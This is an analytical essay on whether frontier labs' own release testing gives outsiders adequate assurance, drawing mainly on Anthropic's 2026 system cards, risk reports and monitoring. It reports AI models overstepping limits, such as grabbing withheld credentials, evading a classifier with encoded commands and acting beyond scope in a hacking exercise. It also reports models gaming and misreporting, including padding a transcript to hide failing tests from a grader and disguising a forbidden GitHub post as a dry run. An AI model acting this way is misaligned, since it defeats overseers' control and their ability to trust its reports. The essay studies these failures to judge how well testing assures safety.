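# Is a Lab's Own Release Testing Adequate External Assurance of a Frontier Model?

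## What does a lab claim when it says a model has been tested for release?

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a new model, a company has its own staff test it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, then publishes its own account of the results. Customers, insurers and governments rely heavily on that account because few of them can see the tests behind it. Whether they should is a question about external assurance, which is justified confidence among people outside the company that a safety claim is true.

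### The documents behind a release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at performance no more than a year behind the state of the art.

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"). Two checkpoints of the same model can behave differently, so a test result describes the checkpoint that was tested, which may not be the one customers get. Anthropic also makes "helpful-only" versions without safeguards, which it uses to measure raw ability.

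A system card comes out with a model and reports the company's tests and its reasons for release. A risk report is a periodic argument about the overall risk from all of a company's models and safeguards. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, presents its case on misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) as eight numbered claims, starting with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. System cards and risk reports depend on each other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its July model, Claude Opus 5, explains that a card covers one new model and whether and how it changes the latest overall assessment.

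Both rest on a safety framework, the published policy in which a company sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from GovAI, an AI governance research institute. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is called the Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic's policy is voluntary, and the company keeps a separate framework for complying with laws such as California's SB 53.

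### One release, step by step

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, runs to more than 240 pages. Opus 4.8 was then the company's most capable model on general sale, but it was less capable than Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations. Much of the argument for release depended on this difference in capability.

Testing started during training. Anthropic usually evaluates several snapshots of a model, then bases its judgement on the release candidates and the trend leading up to them. It can use automated evaluations, red teaming (in which specialists try to draw out dangerous behaviour) and uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a hazardous task. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used only automated evaluations in its chemical and biological weapons testing. It reasoned that Opus 4.8 needed less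 testing because it was weaker than Mythos Preview, which had already gone through the full set and stayed below the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic also skipped a new staff survey on the model's research ability.

Subject-matter experts then interpreted the results, which required judgement. Opus 4.8 had outscored Mythos Preview on two of the biological tests, which was awkward for an argument that rested on Opus 4.8 being the weaker model. The experts attributed one result to a grading script that had wrongly penalised Mythos Preview. For the other, they added a new measure that they considered closer to real use, and Opus 4.8 did worse on it. Both explanations may well be right, but the card includes only the reasoning and not the script or transcripts that a sceptic would want to inspect.

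Anthropic next sought internal feedback. Besides asking staff, it experimented by giving an instance of Mythos Preview access to many internal Slack channels and prompting it to compare a near-final draft of the alignment section with what employees had been saying to one another. According to that review, the draft was broadly accurate, but no evaluation tested specifically for training-gaming, in which a model adapts its behaviour to whatever training rewards. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of this, and went ahead with the release.

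The material finally went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, who made what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination" of how the new model affected the most recent risk report. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Under this version, the officer approves deployment decisions, proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, and receives staff reports of possible breaches. The chief executive must also approve risk reports, and the two then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who have no financial stake and elect some of the directors. No organisation outside Anthropic's governance has to agree.

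Anthropic also wrote the standard that the officer applied. It reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on 26 May, two days before the date on the card. The company considered the change a clarification and believed its earlier arguments would hold under either wording.

Anthropic states near the front of the card that it ran most of the evaluations in-house, and it made the same statement for Opus 5. Outsiders also contributed. For example, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics graded one of the biological design tasks, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests.

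Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks from releasing Opus 4.8 "remain low given our current mitigations", and that the risk from misaligned behaviour was very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview existed. These claims are narrower than "the model is safe". The first depends on safeguards that are partly outside the model. Both are largely comparative, because Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 added little to a level of risk it had already assessed and accepted.

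When a lab compares a new model with an earlier baseline, any weakness in the assessment of that baseline also weakens the comparison. On automated research, the danger that AI systems could take over or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 referred readers back to the company's February 2026 risk report. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed that part of the report in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. The February report therefore gave the card little support on this point, though METR's finding does not show that Opus 4.8 was dangerous.

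### Three questions that people run together

"The model passed its tests" can sound like an answer to three questions: whether the model is safe enough to release, whether the lab has good reason to think so, and whether people outside the lab do.

A lab might release a harmless model on thin evidence and be lucky. It might also have excellent evidence that nobody else can see, so its own confidence is justified but an outsider's would be a guess. External assurance concerns only whether people outside the lab have good reason to think the model is safe.

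In practice, reviewers split their verdicts along these lines. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November about the August report, agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR therefore accepted Anthropic's conclusion about safety while doubting part of the reasoning around it.

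A recent delay shows another way these questions can have different answers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed the release of its newest model and limited its use by staff. Amodei wrote that the classifiers meant to catch misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. The lab judged that the model was not yet safe to release and delayed it at real commercial cost, which is evidence that internal testing can stop a release. Outsiders may fairly count this in the company's favour. But the delay does not let them check the standard that the classifiers missed, or verify for themselves whether the classifiers meet it when the model is released.

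Outsiders should not simply adopt the confidence of a lab that seems careful, because a careful lab and a careless one can publish cards that look much alike. Brundage and colleagues note that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. They also cite the poor record of firms "checking their own homework" in other industries, and the company that writes the card earns money from the release. Published accounts rarely let a reader tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. These concerns apply even when a lab acts in good faith.

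### Who does the checking

Most of the Opus 4.8 card is self-assessment, in which the lab designs the test, runs it, interprets the result and decides what to publish. Self-assessment is useful because nobody else has the same access to training records, early checkpoints or the daily experience of hundreds of staff, and much of what the public knows about these models' faults comes from labs' own disclosures.

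Testing by a contractor that the lab chooses adds outside expertise. For Opus 4.8, the security firm Gray Swan attacked the model with hidden malicious instructions and hosted a one-week contest in which expert red teamers competed for prizes, which gave them an incentive to break the model. However, Anthropic picked the firm, worked with it on the set-up and reported the results in its own document. A reader learns more from such a test than from a purely internal one, but still relies on the lab to choose what to test and publish.

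Independent verification also requires a body that the lab does not control to check the lab's claim, using evidence beyond the published account. METR's November review comes close. Anthropic gave the reviewers a private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data. The company could redact confidential material from what METR published, but METR could disclose that text had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that text.

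Anthropic's own policy similarly requires that its external reviewers have no financial interest in the company, and it rules out teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and firms like it. Anthropic applies this external review to risk reports but not to the system card that accompanies each release.

Some testing arrangements are not clearly internal or external. Anthropic does not control the UK AI Security Institute, but the institute needs the company's cooperation to test a model before release, and readers of the card see Anthropic's summary of the institute's findings. Johnson also reported that Anthropic has embedded METR, SecureBio and Accenture within the company with "employee-like access". Such access lets an evaluator see more, but how freely it can publish depends on the terms of the agreement.

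### Four tests of adequacy

Evidence for a release can fall short in relevance, sufficiency, coverage or independence. A lab needs the first three to justify its own confidence, and outsiders need all four.

Evidence is relevant if it bears on the claim. Anthropic used to judge how close its models were to replacing its researchers by testing them on automated research tasks. Recent models then exceeded the highest human scores on many of those tasks, and the company stopped basing its decision on them, because a test that every new model passes can't distinguish a useful assistant from a substitute for a senior scientist. For Opus 4.8, it gave most weight to its employees' experience of working with the model every day, which is more relevant to the question but harder for anyone else to examine.

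Sufficiency concerns the amount of testing. One of the card's tests of hidden malicious instructions had only 14 cases, so a single case going the other way moved the result by 7.1 percentage points. Ruling out rare behaviour takes many more cases. If a behaviour never appears in *n* independent trials, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without the behaviour, under conditions like those of real use. At that rate, the behaviour would appear about 100 times in every million requests.

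Evidence is independent when someone with no stake in the release has checked it. Feedback from Anthropic's staff is not independent, however frank, and neither is a review by another Anthropic model. A contractor chosen by the lab is partly independent, depending on how much of its income comes from the lab and who decides what it may publish.

Coverage is how well the tests fit the system as people will use it. Anthropic's alignment assessment deals mainly with the model itself rather than particular products such as the Claude app or Claude Code, and the company notes that it leaves out changes in behaviour caused by those products or by external safeguards. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to judge a whole system by one part tested in isolation. Professional red teamers' attacks on Opus 4.8 as it browsed the web with extended reasoning switched on succeeded in 31.5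 per cent of attempts without Anthropic's safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. The company applies such safeguards by default in most but not all of its agentic products, so neither figure describes every customer's risk.

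## What does use inside the company show before release?

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, and it usually starts weeks before customers get the model. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it published the system card. Pilot-use reports combine what staff and early testers report from such use with the company's monitoring of it. For Mythos Preview, they revealed serious problems that earlier checks had missed, but by then staff had already let the model act on the company's own systems.

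### Internal use carries its own risk

A model inside a lab can reach things that a customer's copy can't, such as unreleased code, staff credentials and the computers used to develop its successors. In its August risk report, Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment it considers most relevant is more likely to come from internal use than from external use. Keeping a model from the public therefore leaves much of this risk in place.

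Some models see heavy in-house use before any release. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) described two successors to Claude Mythos 5, called only Model 1 and Model 2. Anthropic's researchers were using Model 2, the stronger one, to write software and automate engineering. The public learned about it from the August risk report.

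Safeguards on non-public use can also be weaker than those on the product. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months while its bioweapon classifiers were off.

Even testing can do damage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models under evaluation gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic was deliberately running the models without cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured third-party test environment let them reach the internet. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated misalignment risk as low rather than very low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cyber evaluations.

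### The check before staff got access

Anthropic used to let staff work with a model snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Mythos Preview's abilities grew so much in training that the company added a step. For 24 hours, Anthropic limited the model to a small testing group and kept it out of agentic tools such as Claude Code, in which a model can run commands and edit files. This was meant to catch a model that might act against the company from inside its systems.

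Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick assessments of the model in parallel. One was an automated behavioural audit, in which one AI model puts another through many scenarios. They also ran a version of the audit that suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test. They checked whether the model would deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, and how well it could reason without writing anything down. They gave it a week of real prompts from staff coding sessions. Security specialists also tried to get it to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the company's most sensitive cryptographic keys. Research leaders reviewed a single recommendation before they opened access.

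The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The snapshot refused to help with the thefts even under pressure, and in one case revealed a malicious system prompt to the user instead of acting on it. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor flagging it. It also tended to misrepresent its own work, for example by claiming to have completed steps it had not done or knowingly submitting incorrect proofs in difficult mathematics.

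Anthropic later described the exercise as a coarse check for the most acute risks. It had not tested the model hard enough in the long autonomous sessions that worried the company most. The auditing model had trouble faking very long transcripts, and testers need many transcripts to see a rare behaviour. Because only a few people had access, they used the model in a narrower range of settings, and the deadline led testers to focus on blatant failures.

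The most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, a commentary from a security think tank, called the new review an important and overlooked detail and pointed out the same gap. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know how much risk the early versions posed when it first deployed them internally.

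Passing this check is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave well over months of work. It is better evidence against crude failures, since the check would probably have caught a model willing to steal its own weights on request. Anthropic said it would repeat the check for future models, and its August risk report has a section on the process.

### How reports from real work reach the lab

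The simplest source of evidence is feedback from early users. Anthropic asks staff and outside partners with early access what they think of a model, and tracks comments about its character and alignment. This is less structured than a survey such as the one in its February 2026 risk report, and it depends on someone noticing a problem and reporting it.

The second channel is automated monitoring. In its alignment risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to read records of internal use after the fact. One monitor reads the new model's outputs and reasoning. It covers most staff, checking all their traffic from the most common agent tools and a sample of the rest. A second monitor also reads the prompts, for a smaller sample and for anything the first one flagged. Filters remove common false alarms, and a summarising tool picks out the most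 worrying cases. Each week, researchers read about 50 trajectories, which are records of what the model did on a task.

When Anthropic staff notice something strange, they report it on the company's internal Slack and decide how much effort to put into investigating it. Major problems are more likely to get a dedicated team than rare failures with no clear path to serious harm. Anthropic did not evaluate how well these investigations catch a misaligned model.

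The pipeline caught several of the most dangerous actions during Mythos Preview's deployment, along with some dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected. Mythos Preview also twice mass-deleted computing jobs by accident. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the later filters did not pass them on to researchers, and the staff running those jobs presumably noticed sooner. Anthropic thinks the filters were focused on more serious risks.

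In August, Anthropic said that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. Earlier records, including those used for the spring system cards, have larger gaps.

### What staff and monitors found

Anthropic counted "a few dozen significant incidents" during internal deployment of Mythos Preview. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation, it stopped all similar evaluations that colleagues were running, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another time, it posted an internal user's code-related material on a public web page against the user's wishes. In several cases, early versions searched the computer's memory and obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld.

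Nearly all the incidents, and all the most severe ones, involved earlier versions. Anthropic adjusted the training several times in response, which was probably the most useful result of internal deployment for the eventual users. Staff who used the final version still complained most often that it continued tasks when it should have waited for a person. Outside partners reported no serious alignment incidents in a small pilot, but a pilot of that size would probably miss rare ones.

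For Claude Opus 4.8, the informal complaints were milder. Anthropic heard that the model was overconfident and argumentative, that it stopped work early, and that it sometimes deleted files when it was debatable whether the task required it. Several people reported that it told them to go to bed. Monitoring found some stranger behaviour. In one session, an automated grader kept sending Opus 4.8 back to work because the transcript contained evidence of failing tests. The model opened the grader's script, found that the grader read only the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript, and set out to fill that space with clean results so that the grader would no longer receive the failures.

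The two cards attach numbers to some of these behaviours.

| Model | Behaviour found by monitoring | Reported frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Trying to get around restrictions to finish a task | Under 1 in 10,000 completions |
| Mythos Preview | Starting other agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Under 1 in 10,000 completions |
| Mythos Preview | Clearly dishonest behaviour | Under 1 in 500,000 completions |
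| Mythos Preview | Putting confidential material on externally accessible web pages | Under 1 in 500,000 completions |
| Mythos Preview | Trying to manipulate an AI judge | Fewer than 10 instances |
| Opus 4.8 | Trying to bypass a block on certain websites | Under 1 in 10,000 monitored completions |

A completion is a single model output, and a long agentic session can contain hundreds. If a behaviour occurs in 1 in 10,000 completions and each session has 100 completions, up to 1 in 100 sessions could include it. Anthropic's per-completion rates therefore look more reassuring than per-session rates would, and per-session rates are closer to what a customer would care about.

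Anthropic found the worst examples from Opus 4.8 less concerning than those from Mythos Preview, but said the smaller scale of internal use before release may have influenced this. If two models behave identically, the worst case recorded will still tend to be milder for the one used in fewer sessions. Monitoring did not find overtly malicious actions or long-running strategic deception in either model.

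Anthropic's newest released models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. The November launch page, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), reports that during prerelease testing the model helped engineers complete otherwise infeasible software migrations, and that testers found it communicated more clearly than its predecessors. A launch page naturally favours successes, so readers need the system card to learn about failures. Mowshowitz's commentary on the card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), shows that it has a section on behaviour during pilot use.

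Evidence from inside OpenAI and Google comes from an outside study, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026). The report, which also included Anthropic and Meta, covered 16 February to 16 March and analysed 44 documented incidents of misalignment. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start minimal "rogue deployments", meaning copies or agents running outside the company's control. The study shows that the problem extends beyond one lab. The count of 44 is harder to use because it depends on how much each company used its agents and how hard it looked for incidents, so a company that monitors carefully may well report more of them.

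### What real work adds to a test

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes evidence from real work more valuable. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic linked this recognition to a specific choice Mythos 5.2 made in 43 per cent of audit transcripts. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that telling Fable 5.2 it was in a benchmark cut its rate of shortcuts in one environment from 34 to 7 per cent.

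Anthropic's main answer to this problem is pilot use, and it calls the data "inherently immune". That is largely right, because real work contains no test to recognise. But a model can often tell from the surrounding code and messages that it is working at Anthropic, and could in principle behave differently elsewhere. Not all monitored traffic is real work, either. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic monitored evaluation transcripts as well as ordinary use, and the attempts to bypass website blocks occurred during evaluations.

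Real work also includes long sessions on networked computers, which Anthropic's automated audits struggled to imitate, and accidents that a test designer would be unlikely to invent. When a safety classifier had an outage, Mythos Preview tried unsuccessfully to get past the classifier by encoding its commands. An earlier version had instructions to take only read-only actions but needed information it could get only by posting a comment on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It wrote a command that would have posted the comment while printing a message that this was only a dry run. When the system denied the command, the model claimed the command had been an accident.

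One such case shows that a model can do something, but showing that it won't is much harder and depends on how many sessions the lab has watched.

### How much a clean record can rule out

Suppose staff complete 100,000 sessions with the final version of a model and no serious event occurs. If every session independently has the same probability *p* of a serious event, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^100,000. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3 in 100,000, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This value is the upper bound on *p* at 95 per cent confidence, and it matches the rule of three, which puts the bound at about 3/*n* after *n* sessions without an event.

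At a rate of 3 in 100,000, a billion public sessions would produce 30,000 serious events. That rate is the highest still reasonably compatible with the record, so the true number could be far lower, or zero. But a lab with only this record could not rule out 30,000.

It also assumes that somebody would notice every event. If staff and monitors notice only half, the clean record limits the rate of noticed events to 3 in 100,000, so the bound on all events doubles to 6 in 100,000, or 60,000 in a billion sessions.

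Researchers plausibly see about half of the problem cases that arise in internal use. Anthropic tested its monitor on seven internal transcripts that it had chosen for reckless behaviour or security risk, and the newer version flagged five. In a separate trial, it added five transcripts from an internal exercise to a day's traffic, and the later filters passed on four. If a case had to get through both stages at those rates, researchers would see about 57 per cent of cases. This estimate is rough because the samples are tiny and staff will catch some problems that the monitors miss. METR put the monitors' catch rate above 80 per cent, but in artificial scenarios.

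Real sessions are not independent either. An engineer may use a model hundreds of times on the same codebase with similar instructions. If the 100,000 sessions came from 1,000 people and each person's sessions were nearly identical, the record would provide about as much evidence as 1,000 independent sessions. The upper bound would then be about 3 in 1,000, a hundred times higher.

The count should also restart whenever the lab changes the model. Anthropic found clear cover-ups by earlier versions of Mythos Preview in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and none by the final version. That is encouraging, but if the earlier rate was just under one in a million, it would take about three million clean transcripts from the final version to show an improvement at the same level of confidence. Anthropic does not say alongside this claim how many transcripts came from the final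 version. Sessions with earlier versions can't simply be added to that number, because Anthropic changed the training to make the model behave differently.

### Staff are not a sample of the public

All these figures carry over to the public only if internal and public sessions are alike, and they differ in several ways.

Staff know the technology, generally want the model to work, and answer to an employer, whereas some members of the public are trying to do harm. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a spying campaign, thought to be state-backed, that used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations. Criminal groups and hacktivists now run similar campaigns. No amount of ordinary work by Anthropic's engineers can show how often a model would help such people. The paper also introduces a method in which Claude assesses the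 safety of its own conversations. Since June, this method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, so a lab is still learning how people misuse its models long after release.

Harmless public use is varied too. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes a team in Burkina Faso turning clinic registers into dashboards and health workers using Claude in an Ebola outbreak response. Anthropic also surveyed 81,000 users in 159 countries. By contrast, most of the internal incidents the company describes come from software engineering and research, where its staff would recognise a bad answer more readily than many customers would in other fields.

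Internal use can also miss faults that depend on particular tools. Anthropic once trained a model to insert bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same external memory file. The company's alignment audit missed this. Its monitoring could detect the bugs, but staff were not using the model in the way that would trigger them, so ordinary internal use would not have revealed them. If a customer later connected such a model to a suitable memory tool, the fault would first appear after release.

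More internal sessions of the usual kind would not show how the model behaves in kinds of session that staff never have. Suppose that one public session in 10,000 is of such a kind. A billion public sessions would include 100,000 of these, and the internal record would give no upper bound on how many of them go wrong. A few weeks of internal use may also end before new tools or habits appear.

Reckless workarounds, by contrast, may well be more common inside the company than in average public use, because Anthropic's staff give models long tasks, powerful tools and access to valuable systems. Someone who asks a chatbot to plan dinner gives it few opportunities for such workarounds. A lab could make the comparison more useful by publishing the number of sessions for each version, broken down by task, tool and level of access. Customers could then see how much of the record resembles their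 own use.

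## What do automated tests show, and what can they miss?

Automated tests can cover situations that never come up when a lab's own staff use a model at work. An Anthropic engineer has no reason at work to ask a model for help with fraud or a weapon, but a test can include that request and be repeated for every new model. Some tests measure how a model behaves, and others measure what it can do. Both kinds find many faults. But the developer usually picks the scenarios, another AI model often grades the results, and the newest models frequently recognise that they are being tested.

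### How a behavioural audit works

An automated behavioural audit begins with a seed instruction, which describes a situation to explore. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic used about 1,300 seeds, most of them handwritten. Some described attempts at misuse, and others gave the model a chance to misbehave on its own initiative. The rest included routine work and odd situations meant to draw out surprising but harmless behaviour.

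Another AI model, the investigator, turns each seed into a scenario. It writes the opening instructions, plays the user, and invents tools and the results they return. It can also write part of the tested model's side of the conversation, to see whether the model continues something harmful that it appears to have started. If one approach doesn't work, the investigator can rewind the conversation and try another, so a single investigation can include dozens of conversations.

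Invented tools are only as convincing as the investigator can make them, so Anthropic connected some sessions to real, isolated computers, which the tested model could operate through a Linux desktop or Claude Code. Some coding sessions contained copies of Anthropic's own codebases and started from records of real staff sessions. For Opus 4.8, the company added 23 scenarios based on real sessions that offered especially good opportunities to subvert Anthropic or its safety work.

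A judge model then reads the record and scores the tested model on several dozen dimensions, such as deception, sycophancy and reckless use of tools. Scores go up to 10, and lower is better on most dimensions. Mythos Preview and a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7 both served as investigators for every seed. Anthropic expected the helpful-only model to be good at drawing out misuse. This produced about 2,600 investigations of each tested model, and the card reports averages across them.

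Anthropic ran the same audit on earlier models. An average deception score means little by itself, because it depends on how provocative the seeds are, but a drop from one model to the next is easier to interpret. Switching investigators never reversed a statistically significant difference between two models, so the rankings don't seem to depend on which investigator was used.

### What the 2026 audits found

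Opus 4.8 improved on Opus 4.7 on most measures and roughly matched Mythos Preview. Anthropic found no sign that Opus 4.8 pursued a coherent, dangerous goal across different situations. But the model occasionally went along with extreme requests even without elaborate attempts to trick it, and it gave substantial help to simulated users trying to develop biological weapons. Anthropic relies on safeguards outside the model to handle such requests. The audit also showed that the model's answers to contested political questions could shift towards the view most associated with the language of the question.

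By September, the audit had grown to about 2,100 seeds and 4,100 investigations per model. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse on overall misaligned behaviour than Opus 5, which Anthropic had described in July as its most aligned model to date on this audit. According to Anthropic's September card, Mythos 5.1 was more willing than Opus 5 to help with misuse and more likely to believe users who said they had authorisation. It was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim it had finished a task. Anthropic published the worse overall score even though it was awkward for a company selling the newer model, which is some evidence that the audit is more than a formality.

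The September card also partly fills a gap in the Opus 4.8 assessment, which left out the model's external safeguards. Anthropic ran about 720 investigations per model with such safeguards switched on. When a classifier stopped Fable 5.1 and passed the conversation to an older model, behaviour got slightly worse on several dimensions because the older model was less well aligned. The older model was also less capable of helping with anything dangerous, so the handover may still have reduced the risk of misuse.

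Anthropic's own audit is designed for Claude models. To compare models from different companies, Anthropic used Petri, a similar open-source tool it created, which the non-profit Meridian Labs now maintains. Meridian and the UK AI Security Institute ran 346 seed scenarios on each model and averaged the scores of three judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Opus 4.8 scored as the best-aligned publicly accessible model on nearly all of the six reported measures. However, Petri's scenarios are harder to make realistic because it has no access to real tools or staff sessions.

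### Tests of ability

In an automated capability test, the tester gives the model a fixed set of problems, such as finding a software flaw or planning a laboratory procedure, and a program or another model marks the answers. A low score on a hard test can support a claim that the model is not yet dangerous. Once a model does very well, the test can no longer show how much more the model could do.

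Outside testers have run into this limit too. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved before, and METR could not establish a bound from the tasks alone. METR still thought the model probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgement partly on trends from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

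METR (2026) concluded that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It relied mainly on the model's strong performance on one benchmark task and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and a researcher interview. As tests become too easy, even outside evaluators rely more on what the lab tells them.

Some abilities are hard to test automatically, however difficult the test is. When Anthropic measured how well a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign, the score fell within the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. But the test seemed to have become too easy, and it used simulated people as targets. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive.

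### The developer chooses the scenarios

A model could do well on an audit because it had trained on something similar. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic guarded against this by not using the same tooling, prompts or detailed scenario designs in its alignment evaluations as in training. This makes a good score more meaningful for the scenarios tested, but the audit can still miss problems that would appear only in scenarios nobody thought to write.

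Anthropic found one such gap through training rather than testing. Early in the training of Mythos 5.1, it noticed that some computer tasks opened on a login screen without giving the model a password. Training was rewarding attempts to guess common passwords or create new access keys. Anthropic only then wrote a dedicated test for this behaviour. Every production Claude model it tried, including earlier ones, searched for login details in every run. Mythos 5.1 attempted more egregious workarounds in about 20 per cent of runs.

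Incidents also shape what the tests cover. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute gave to Mythos 5, with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The institute published its account on 4 August. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, introduced audit scenarios about breaking out of a test environment and about doing harm after deciding that a situation isn't real. Mythos 5.1 did about as well on these as Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. The new scenarios are useful, but they cover a fault that testers had already seen.

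Anthropic gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for its audit scores. These show how much a score might change if the company ran more investigations of the same kind. They can't account for scenarios the audit left out, so even a very narrow interval doesn't rule out a serious gap in the testing.

Averages can also hide rare events. If one transcript in 2,600 scores 10 instead of 1, the average rises by less than 0.004. Researchers might notice that transcript if they read it, but a reader looking at a bar chart would not. Anthropic had Mythos 5 review the Mythos 5.1 assessment, and the review noted thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterise, and called this an inherent limitation of such tests.

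A model might exploit that limitation by misbehaving so rarely that a small test would probably miss it. To test whether Opus 4.8 could do this, Anthropic told it to take a harmless action, such as using a particular variable name, 1 per cent of the time, and sampled it 4,000 times in each of several settings. With a random string in the prompt, the model took the action in 0.28 per cent of samples. Without such help, it never did. Opus 4.8 therefore seems poor at deliberately misbehaving at a low rate. But a small test could still miss faults that are rare by accident, such as those that depend on an unusual combination of tools, because they don't require this skill.

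Tests based on earlier models' failures also tend to make new models look better than they are. Anthropic once built a set of prompts by keeping the ones on which Opus 4.6 made up the results of tools it didn't have. Opus 4.6 was bound to do badly on that set, so any later model's improvement over it looks larger than it would on a fresh set. For the browser attacks in the Opus 4.8 card, professional red teamers worked against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic warns that these attacks may miss weaknesses particular to the new model.

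### The judge can be wrong

Claude models did the investigating and scoring in Anthropic's Opus 4.8 audit, and they might be lenient with one another. Anthropic has tested for this by showing a model transcripts of unacceptable behaviour and telling it that either Claude or another company's model produced them. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient when told Claude had produced them, but only by about 0.1 points out of 10.

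That experiment measures favouritism towards a name. Two related models might also reason in similar ways, so that an excuse that convinces the model being judged also convinces the judge. Anthropic raises this possibility about a separate test in which Opus 4.7 graded how well Opus 4.8 followed the company's written principles, though it doubts that this explains much of Opus 4.8's strong result. Petri uses judges from three companies, which offers some protection because they are less likely to share every blind spot.

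Rare behaviour is hard to detect reliably, even with an accurate judge. If a model does something serious in one investigation in 1,000, an audit of 4,100 will contain about four cases. A judge that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless transcripts will add about 41 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in ten will be genuine. Researchers can read the 45 or so flagged transcripts and separate the real cases from the false alarms. A serious case that the judge scored as harmless is much harder to find, because it is one of more than 4,000 transcripts that nobody has a particular reason to read.

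Anthropic used an automated judge to check whether Opus 4.8 was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, on tests of dangerous capabilities. The judge, Mythos Preview, graded 780 transcripts, and a researcher reviewed five because of their scores. None of the five showed clear signs of deliberate underperformance. This review could catch false alarms, but not anything the judge had missed in the other 775 transcripts.

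Human reviewers also make mistakes. When peralice ran Fable 5.2 on an unfinished benchmark that gives models tempting opportunities to cheat, the automated grader marked some solutions as cheating. The model's explanations were so plausible that the grader seemed to have a bug, and a quick human check nearly overruled it. A closer look showed that the grader was right and that Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers in its own code, in ways that changed what its solutions were really doing.

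### How hard did the testers try?

Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's full ability. A low score is good evidence that a model can't do something only if the testers gave it a fair chance to succeed. Refusals are the simplest obstacle to this. Anthropic's ordinary model scores low on some biological tests when it declines to answer, so the company runs them on a helpful-only version.

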